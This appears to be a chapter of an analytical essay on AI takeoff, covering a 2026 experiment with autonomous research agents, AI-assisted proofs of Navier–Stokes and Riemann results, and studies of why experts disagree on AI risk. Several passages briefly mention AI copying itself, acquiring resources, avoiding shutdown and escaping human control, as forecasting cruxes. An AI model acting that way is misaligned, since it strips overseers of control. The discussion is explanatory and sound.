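In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do AI research without human direction. They gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data in tables has changed in ways that could make a model unreliable. The answers weren't online, so the agents couldn't look them up.

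Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use and access to rented chips. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper on the conference's scale of 1 to 6. One paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents could do the engineering. They fixed faults on the rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. Their judgement was much worse. They started with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors', but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, inconclusive tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

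The agents also responded badly to criticism. They had other AI systems review their drafts, and these reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found. But the agents mostly added caveats to their claims instead of changing their approach.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could greatly speed up progress, because developers could use reinforcement learning to train agents to satisfy it. Their experiment can't show whether such a reviewer exists. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked as accurate as a reliable one.

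Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. But the papers were poor enough that a little bias probably didn't change the verdicts. A second test of one question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar results. Newer models may do better. According to gentic.news, Anthropic found that its best model chose a better next step than the human researcher in 51 per cent of cases in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. That suggests models are getting better at judging single steps, but the agents in this experiment went wrong over several days.

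It's also unclear how much AI research needs this kind of judgement. Some of the research consists of improving a score that a program can check, such as how fast a model trains, and agents have already beaten human experts at some tasks of this type. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies comes from such work. If most of it does, agents could speed up AI development a great deal even if no conference would accept the papers they write.

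### Which measurement bears on a takeoff

These studies measure the share of work that AI does, how much each person produces, and how fast AI improves. Either of the first two can increase a lot while the third increases only a little.

Anthropic's 26 per cent is the share of work that Claude leads, and the same share is compatible with different speedups. If researchers used to do 100 units of work a month and Claude takes over 26 of them without needing any of their time, the researchers can do the remaining 74 in 74 per cent of the time. The company then works about 1.35 times as fast. If the researchers instead still do all 100 units, and Claude adds 35 that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, such as extra charts, Claude's share is again 26 per cent (35 out of 135), but the important work goes no faster. Claude might also be speeding up work that it doesn't lead, which the share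 leaves out.

Individual output doesn't translate directly into progress either. The fourfold estimate mentioned earlier comes from a March 2026 survey in which 130 of Anthropic's research staff estimated how much more they produced with AI. METR's first trial is a reason to doubt such self-reported estimates. Even if this one is right, progress needn't be four times as fast, because research effort has diminishing returns, which λ measures in the growth model.

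Anthropic has reported that it found no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress, but METR very roughly estimates that Anthropic is already progressing about twice as fast as in previous years. Both could be right if the speed-up was recent, or if they measured progress differently. A fourfold gain in staff output or a 26 per cent share of work would not be enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

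Some of the apparent acceleration may have causes other than AI helping researchers. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic's Mythos may have been such a large advance because the company trained it with an unusually large increase in computing power, which it might not be able to repeat.

The overall pace therefore matters more for a takeoff than the other two measures, but only the part of it that AI causes counts. AI has to contribute enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself, not just speed up once. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that AI did not yet contribute that much.

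A direct test would give similar teams of AI researchers the same computing power, let only some teams use AI, and compare how much each team improved a model. Repeating the test with each new generation of AI would show whether the advantage was growing. But the trial would face METR's problem on a larger scale, because companies would have to ask some of their best researchers to work without AI for months.

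## AI discoveries in mathematics and science as a test of creativity

The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering but poor at judging which ideas to pursue, much as Deutsch would expect. Yet in the autumn of 2026 AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. These results are a good test of Deutsch's claim that present AI doesn't create new explanations, because outsiders can inspect them, unlike most research inside AI companies.

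### Four kinds of achievement

A discovery can involve at least four achievements:

1. Solving a stated problem. Someone has posed a question, and it's clear what would count as an answer.
2. Proving a conjecture. Someone has guessed that a general statement is true, and the prover has to show that it holds in every case.
3. Proposing a worthwhile problem. Nobody had asked the question, and it turns out to matter.
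4. Forming a new explanatory concept. Einstein did this when he explained gravity as the curvature of space and time.

The list is ordered by how much the discoverer has to supply, not by difficulty. Proving a famous conjecture can be far harder than posing a decent problem, and may require a new concept.

Deutsch's doubts are mainly about proposing problems and forming concepts. Aschieri, in *WHAT IS CREATIVITY?*, similarly distinguishes analytic intelligence, which solves problems by modifying known concepts, from synthetic intelligence, which creates new ones. Aschieri thinks the leading models have plenty of analytic intelligence.

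### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal AI system had proved that such a flow can break down.

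International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI first had nearly 100 agents spend 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. OpenAI then had about 10,000 agents work on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, the equivalent of one agent working non-stop for a century. Another model translated the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

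People supplied the problem and some reason to think it could now be solved. OpenAI started work on it after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. The two men later accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

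Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the 166-page proof by OpenAI's system was technically correct, but they had learned very little from it. The system had to find out whether the answer was yes or no and prove it, but people had already posed the question and decided that it was important.

In November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed, with AI's help, the stronger result that a flow can break down even when no outside force acts on the fluid. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, says many mathematicians regard this unforced case as the real problem. The pair had not yet released a numerical calculation that their proof depends on, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked the claim.

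### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis is about a function whose zeros determine how far the number of primes strays from a standard estimate. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann guessed that all the relevant zeros lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, which he had developed with Anthropic's Claude.

Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. The Clay institute hasn't decided whether he can receive the prize. Its president told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of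 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof has had unusually thorough checks. A computer can confirm that each step follows from the last, but people have to check that the final statement is the real hypothesis and not an easier one with the same name. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that, within a day, volunteers ran the proof through several independently written checking programs and compared Alpöge's theorem with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Mathematicians are also examining a rival 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

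Claude and Alpöge therefore proved a conjecture, and they may also have produced a new idea. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In October he guessed that a proof might come in 2050. Either those 17 million lines contain a new idea of the kind Tao described, or the problem needed less originality than mathematicians had thought. Alpöge leans towards the second view, since he says the hypothesis "should be easy" and expects most of his argument to turn out to be unnecessary.

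Nobody can yet tell whether Claude contributed a new concept to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao on the result: "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." Mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for decades and wanted a proof to explain why it was true. This fits Deutsch's distinction between explanatory knowledge and merely correct answers well. But Tao's comment describes what people had understood within days of the release. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already drafted a guide to the methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). If he or others find a new concept in the proof, they will also have to establish whether it came from Claude or from Alpöge.

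### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each group answers one problem, the model produced significant results on about 9 per cent of the problems, by OpenAI's judgement. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems for which computers can't efficiently find even approximate solutions.

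The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised another fourteen, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. By late November about 42 per cent of the main results in the whole collection had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

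Where the proofs hold, the model solved stated problems and proved conjectures. In a few of the manuscripts, it may also have posed the question itself, which would be more interesting. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that they suspected this, because they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this, and it hasn't published the prompts.

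If the mathematicians are right, this challenges Deutsch's view more than the Riemann proof does, because he says present AI doesn't choose its own problems. But a model can produce any number of variations on known questions, so somebody would still have to show that its questions were worth asking. OpenAI could settle whether the model chose the problem by publishing the prompts, and mathematicians will settle whether its questions were worth asking by using the results or ignoring them.

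### Erdős problems and an enzyme

In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Mathematicians had been unable to resolve it for decades, according to Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*. The model had to go against expert opinion, but it was working on a question someone else had posed.

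Famous successes don't show how often AI fails. Epoch AI's set of 68 open Erdős problems gives a better idea. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or about 3 per cent, under a fixed budget, and might have solved more with a larger one. The rate for OpenAI's manuscripts was higher, at roughly 9 per cent, but the models, budgets and problems were all different.

A claim that an AI has solved an open Erdős problem needs a search of the literature as well as a check of the proof. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts.

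Credit is even harder to assign in biology. In September Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new system of enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, according to Reuters. The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

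Working out what an unfamiliar biological system does involves more guessing at explanations than proving a theorem does, so an independent discovery by Claude would have been good evidence against Deutsch's view. If the Copenhagen group is right, people had already found the problem and done much of the work. Anthropic and the group both stand to gain from getting the credit, and no program can check the biology, or who thought of it first, the way Lean checks a proof.

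| Result | Achievement so far | What would place it higher |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Solving a stated problem | Mathematicians find a new idea in it that they can use elsewhere |
| Riemann Hypothesis | Proving a conjecture | They find a new concept in the proof, and it came from Claude |
| 722 manuscripts | Solving stated problems and proving conjectures, where the proofs hold | The model posed some of the problems, and they were worth posing |
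| Two of 68 Erdős problems | Solving stated problems | A solution contains an idea that explains more than the problem itself |
| Enzyme system | Helping with a problem people had already found, if the Copenhagen group is right | Records show that Claude explained the system without the group's findings |

### Hassabis's Einstein test

Hassabis shares much of Deutsch's doubt. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a published conversation (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says that today's systems lack "true creativity" and can't, for example, come up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann Hypothesis. He thinks this is much harder than solving a difficult problem, so Claude's part in proving the hypothesis later that year doesn't refute him.

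Demis Hassabis proposes training a model on what people knew up to 1910, then testing whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He was sure that current systems would fail. *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in June he still thought AI lacked a kind of creativity it needed.

He still expected AGI soon. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) reported his February estimate of five to eight years, which he has since shortened to two or three. He expects present models to form the backbone of AGI, with perhaps a few more breakthroughs as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. So he treats creativity as a missing component that engineers may find by experiment, whereas Deutsch thinks they need a theory of it first.

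Zahavy (2026), a colleague at Google DeepMind, was more pessimistic. *LLMs can't jump* argues that Einstein had too little data to infer his theory from observations, and that he couldn't have deduced his starting assumptions because he deduced everything else from them. Zahavy accepts that a language model could work out the consequences of those assumptions but says it is "structurally incapable" of the jump to them. The autumn's mathematical results don't refute this, since proofs are deductions from accepted axioms. But Zahavy bases this broad claim on a single historical case.

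The Einstein test has the advantage that examiners already know the answer, but it also has practical problems. Much less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a model might fail for lack of data. A single later document left in the training data by mistake, or a hint from an examiner, could reveal the theory. And if the model produced a thousand theories and a physicist picked out the right one, the physicist would have done part of the work.

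According to *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that the test describes superintelligence, because Einstein was so exceptional. He has a point, since almost every physicist alive in 1910 would have failed. So although passing would be strong evidence of creativity, failing would be weak evidence against it.

Deutsch's standard is lower than Hassabis's in that a model wouldn't need to equal Einstein. He thinks ordinary people are creative whenever they work out what something is for. But he also wants the thinker to choose the problem, which makes his standard more demanding in that respect. Einstein noticed for himself that Newton's account of gravity conflicted with special relativity, whereas an examiner who told a model to find a better theory of gravity would already have identified the problem for it. A test closer to Deutsch's standard would give the model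 what had been published by 1910 without asking it a question.

### What output could count against Deutsch

Deutsch doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the 2026 results. His earlier statements point in two directions.

Digital Trends' *the father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person* paraphrases Deutsch as thinking that outputs alone can't prove intelligence. That fits his remark that the sign of AGI would be a published theory. If no output could count against his argument, AI's mathematical results don't weaken it, but AI's failures can't support it either. He could still say that nobody knows how to build a creative machine on purpose, but not that a particular machine lacks creativity, because he would have no way to find out. He doesn't hold people to this standard, since he is sure that humans are creative even though nobody has a theory of human creativity.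 The Decoder quotes him as saying that we know this "by telling their story".

Deutsch's answer to Altman was more open, because he accepted that a model that solved quantum gravity and explained how and why would be enough. By that standard, a much more modest output could also be evidence of creativity. Suppose a model with no assigned question noticed that two accepted ideas conflicted, and resolved the conflict with a concept that wasn't in its training text. Suppose also that a record of its work showed it dropping earlier guesses for good reasons, and that its explanation survived experts' criticism. Deutsch would then have to accept that the model was creative or say what else was missing. None of the 2026 results is known to meet all these conditions.

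An AI could produce an important new concept that experts dismiss for years. In *Terence Tao*, an interview about scientific discovery, Patel points out that Copernicus's model of the planets made less accurate predictions than the older one with the Earth at the centre. Anyone who had judged the two by their predictions would have rejected the better theory. In *Michael Nielsen*, Patel gives an example of an even longer delay. The Greek astronomer Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun, which implied that the stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves. Astronomers did not measure that shift until 1838.

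A takeoff might not require a new concept. Understanding AI suggests that making AI models more capable may take work similar to the mathematics behind the Riemann proof, though nobody knows how well skill at that mathematics would transfer to AI research. If it transfers well, Deutsch could be right about creativity but still wrong to expect no takeoff.

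## Studies of why experts disagree

Better evidence about AI hasn't yet led experts to agree, so some researchers have studied the disagreement itself. They have had the two sides discuss it at length, analyzed each side's arguments, and looked for questions whose answers would change people's minds. Most of this work is about how dangerous AI is, not when AGI will arrive, but people's expectations about takeoff strongly affect how dangerous they think AI is.

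### Eight weeks of structured debate

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of eleven. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group were all domain experts, whom the institute found through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

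For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the debate | 0.10 per cent | 25 per cent |
| The same, after the debate | 0.12 per cent | 20 per cent |
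| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90 per cent | 88 per cent |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Not all of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

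Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the two sides had misunderstood each other, and found that each could summarise the other's arguments well. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* pointed out that the sceptics' summary left out an important part of the concerned group's case, its opening claim that "non-extinction requires many things to go right".

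The omission matters because the sceptics tended to distrust arguments with many steps. If a catastrophe requires five independent things to go wrong, each with an 80 per cent chance, its probability is only 33 per cent. But survival has the same 33 per cent probability if it requires five independent things to go right at the same odds. The arithmetic can support either side, so the two groups needed to settle which outcome depends on a long chain of events. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

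### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

The participants also looked for cruxes, mostly questions that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics said a real demonstration would move them more than theory had. The concerned group would be reassured if years of further progress produced no such finding. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

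There is a mathematical reason not to expect much more. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25 per cent and a sceptic puts it at 1 per cent, and both think there is a 20 per cent chance that METR will find these abilities. If it does, they move to 45 and 3 per cent, and the gap grows from 24 points to 42. If it doesn't, they move to 20 and 0.5 per cent, and the gap shrinks to 19.5. The average gap is still 24 (0.2 × 42 + 0.8 × 19.5), because each person's current estimate already takes both possible answers into account. So, on average, a question will bring two people closer only if they disagree about how likely each answer is.

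A particular answer could still change someone's mind a great deal. In one example from Rosenberg and colleagues, there is a one-in-five chance that the answer to a question would lower a concerned person's estimate from 25 per cent to about 6 per cent.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The questions most likely to change the concerned group's views were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals that people intend. For the sceptics, they were about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI systems. Evidence about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities would have changed neither group's views much, so the benchmark results that dominate public argument would have done little to settle this dispute.

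Most of the questions resolve in 2030. The METR question could be settled sooner, but only by a positive finding. It isn't clear whether any of the cruxes has resolved early. The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so we can't tell from the size of the gap how divided experts are in general.

### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) analysed interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast, in which guests explained their views at length without having to reconcile them with anyone else's. The revised version covers April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, split the summaries into conclusions and the premises behind them, and labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. The study then paired optimistic arguments with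 pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

One pair was LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven disagreements, and four of them followed from a fifth, which was whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. LeCun expects engineers to build a system as clever as a cat, add guardrails, and then move on to smarter systems. The other two disagreements were whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether society's record of developing countermeasures is any guide to a disaster that leaves no second chance.

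Across the whole debate about existential risk, claims about cause and effect made up 29 per cent of the premises but 40 per cent of the root disagreements. Forecasts made up 11 per cent of the premises but 26 per cent of the root disagreements. Facts made up 39 per cent of the premises but 19 per cent of the root disagreements, and values accounted for 11 per cent of the root disagreements. The guests mostly wanted the same outcomes and disagreed about how AI works and what it will do.

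Truong and colleagues also catalogued the arguments about how quickly decisive AI capability could emerge. The most common optimistic argument, made by ten speakers, was that no path to superintelligence was in sight. Fewer argued that takeoff would be slow once it began. Two pointed to the years it takes to build computing infrastructure, and one argued, much as Chollet does, that improving one part of a system creates bottlenecks elsewhere. On the pessimistic side, ten speakers expected self-improving AI to escape human control.

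These results have several weaknesses. One host chose all the guests, and someone who saw no path to superintelligence in 2018 might see one now. The analysis of existential risk includes more than 7,000 pairs of arguments, but they come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked the arguments against summaries also written by language models. Disagreements over facts may be rare partly because speakers often open with facts that nobody disputes.

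The method also doesn't require speakers to be sincere, so it can't show whether the reasons they gave were the ones that had convinced them. Truong and colleagues cite the institute's debate as independent support for their conclusion that causal models and forecasts drive these disputes. Rosenberg and colleagues are less sure, and suggest that worldviews people find hard to put into words and motives unrelated to evidence may also have kept the two sides from agreeing.

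### Familiarity with safety concepts

Some sceptics may not know the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as resources and their own survival. The experts who were least concerned about AI were also the least familiar with such concepts. Even so, 78 per cent of those surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

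Learning these concepts might make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to learn them. The institute's debate suggests that ignorance explains at most part of the disagreement, because its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their minds.

### Three cruxes about AGI

Sarma and colleagues trace the disagreement about AGI itself to three cruxes.

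| Crux | Competing views | Evidence that could settle it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scaling present methods will be enough, or AGI needs a new approach | Whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle unfamiliar problems | It's hard to design a test that separates real generalisation from sophisticated interpolation |
| Diffusion | AGI would transform the economy quickly, or institutions would slow it for decades | How much more capable systems cope with regulation and other barriers | The evidence may not exist until those systems do |
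| Takeoff | AI research would accelerate suddenly, accelerate gradually, or meet lasting bottlenecks | How much AI research is done by AI | Companies keep the best data private, and more automation may only maintain the present pace |

Some critics think present systems fall short of AGI and couldn't invent the design that would reach it. If they're right, their view of capability would largely settle the question of takeoff too, because using these systems to automate research wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion.

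Sarma and colleagues drew these cruxes from published arguments and did not ask people what would change their minds. The institute did ask, and found that capability progress and near-term economic effects were weak cruxes. The findings are compatible, because the institute asked about catastrophe, while Sarma and colleagues were explaining disagreements about when AGI will arrive. Still, resolving an issue that is central to a debate may not change anyone's mind.

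### Money, reputation, access and community

AI companies raise money on the promise of AGI, so their leaders have an interest in short timelines. Some evidence links people's opinions to their jobs. Truong and colleagues found that guests from industry were less likely to reach pessimistic conclusions about AI. Field, Douglas and Krueger found in their interviews that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. But someone who expects AGI soon also has more reason to join an AI company, so the job may not have produced the opinion. Financial interests can also conflict, since a forecast of imminent AGI may attract investors while a warning that it could kill everyone invites regulation.

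A company would have much the same reasons to announce that AGI is near whether it was two years or twenty years from building it. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that AGI is near, but the company's incentive to believe the claim isn't evidence that the claim is false.

The evidence that sceptics are protecting their reputations is thinner. LeCun has proposed his own alternative to language models, so he would benefit professionally if they failed. But a researcher who sincerely expected them to fail would also work on an alternative. Deutsch has kept his main claim through major changes in AI, as we would expect whether he was defending his reputation or still found his argument sound. People who have warned about AI for years have reputations at stake too. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argues that these people have more to lose than superforecasters,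 because if they're right, they are among the most important people in history.

Access to unreleased models gives company researchers an advantage, especially in judging how much AI speeds up their own work. But this access can't easily explain why experts' forecasts differ by several decades, since outsiders can usually test a comparable model within months. Sarma and colleagues also write that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They don't measure how often this happens, but access is probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

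The influence of communities has better support. In the institute's debate, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its members' peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because people would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new information than because they would feel pressure to conform. Learning from peers in this way can be sensible, but when members of a community rely on one another's judgement, agreement among a hundred of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who reached the same view separately. This is a particular worry for the institute's results because of how it recruited the concerned group.

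Experts mean different things by AGI, which explains part of their disagreement about when it will arrive, but less of their disagreement about its danger. Definitions accounted for only 4 per cent of the root disagreements about existential risk among Fridman's guests. The institute gave both groups the same definition of catastrophe, but their median estimates differed by a factor of more than 150.

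### Whether the dispute is mostly about takeoff

Ajeya Cotra, who published an influential model of AI timelines in 2020, thinks the argument is no longer about when AGI will arrive. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she suspects many people who aren't worried about extinction now expect AGI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the world.

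Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. She asks how many years of progress, at the old pace, would happen in each calendar year if by 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would first improve itself for some months, then produce centuries' worth of technology in months or less. In what she calls a slow takeoff, AI must also automate the physical work of making chips and machines, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. She suspects that most sceptics expect AI to speed up research only modestly, or merely to keep it from slowing down.

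If a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons, the leading country could probably impose its will on every other country. The lead would matter far less if AI only slightly sped up research.

The institute's debate supports Cotra's suspicion, though she offers no survey as evidence for it. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100, yet their median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world were 405 years apart. Even if the typical sceptic expected AI to become that capable only in 2100, that would leave 350 years before it took over. Some sceptics explained that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

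However, the question about displacement covered more than takeoff. Participants had to say when AI would dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other species in 2023. Someone who expected superintelligence within months of AGI, but thought people would keep control of it, could reasonably give a very late date. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the groups disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A person can expect a fast takeoff and still be optimistic, as Goertzel is.

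Cotra's description also leaves out many sceptics who still dispute timelines. Deutsch sees no sign of AGI, LeCun doesn't think language models lead to it, and the median forecasts in the main expert surveys are still around the middle of the century.

Part of the apparent disagreement about takeoff may come from definitions, as Cotra recognises. Suppose two people both expect superintelligence in 2040 and agree about every system that companies will build before then. One uses "AGI" for a fairly limited system that arrives in 2028, and the other reserves it for a much more capable one in 2037. They would report takeoffs of twelve years and three years despite expecting the same future. Asking both when specific things will happen, such as the first year in which battery technology makes ten years of progress, would reveal that they agree.

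## Turning conflicting expert views into a probability

Even if experts agreed on definitions, they would still give very different probabilities of a takeoff by any particular date. A non-expert who has to make plans needs a way to turn those estimates into a single probability. Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which two people with the same evidence reason equally well but reach different conclusions.

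### When an equally good judge disagrees

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines five friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each owes $43, and another gets $45. When these two have disagreed in the past, each has been right about half the time. Christensen thinks the first diner should now consider the two answers roughly equally likely.

She might protest that her own sum came to $43, so her friend must have made a mistake. Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, asked in 2005 why that shouldn't count as a reason to trust the friend less. Christensen replies that the disagreement is equally a sign that she made the mistake. If two equally good watches show 4:10 and 4:20, the owner of the first can't assume it's right just because it's on her wrist. In the same way, she has to judge whether she or her friend is more likely to be wrong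 without relying on the disputed calculation.

She doesn't have to take every answer seriously. If her friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, she could dismiss it, because comparing a share with the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends equal weight with an argument about horse races. Two friends judge a long series of races and never learn the official results. Each starts out thinking the other is just as good a judge. Suppose one of them is 70 per cent confident of being right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she will conclude that she was right about seventy times and is the better judge. But she has learned only that they disagreed, which can't show who is better.

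Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, objects that the equal weight view can make a badly supported belief look reasonable. Suppose the evidence supports a 20 per cent chance of rain, but two careless forecasters arrive at 80 and 90 per cent. If they split the difference at 85, their new estimate is reasonable under the equal weight view, regardless of the weather data. Kelly thinks people should go by their total evidence, which includes both the original facts and what others concluded from them. Someone who read the facts correctly may then move less than halfway towards the other person's view. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that because philosophers disagree about the equal weight view, anyone who accepts it has to become less confident of it.

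Kelly is right that the facts still matter when people disagree about them. But Kelly's rule is hard for forecasters to follow, because one who has misread the data usually feels as sure as one who has read them correctly.

### A reader with no answer of their own

A non-expert is more like a diner who has no calculation of their own to defend and hears $43 from one friend and $45 from another. Elga describes complete deference as the simplest case. If his weather forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance of rain, so does he. But nobody can defer completely to both Kokotajlo and Thorstad, because they disagree.

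The arguments still matter to such a reader, because some are easy to check. LeCun's formula for accumulating errors implied that very long answers would almost never be right, and models now produce long answers that are right. A reader can notice this without training in machine learning, just as someone can see that $450 is more than the bill without being good at arithmetic. Most of the arguments about takeoff are harder to check. If a reader finds one convincing, but experts on the other side have known about it for years and still reject it, the reader has probably missed something that at least some of them have seen.

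Giving conflicting views equal weight seems to require suspending judgement on everything controversial, though Elga denies that it does. This would be less drastic for probabilities, since a reader torn between 60 and 10 per cent can choose a figure in between. The weights needn't be equal. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament did better on AI than its superforecasters, which is a reason to trust the experts more on similar questions.

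### Two ways to pool three forecasts

If three experts put the chance of a takeoff by a set date at 60, 10 and 0.5 per cent, their simple average is 23.5 per cent.

The other common method uses odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so the three experts' odds are 1.5, 0.111 and 0.00503. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

(1.5 × 0.111 × 0.00503)^(1/3) ≈ 0.094

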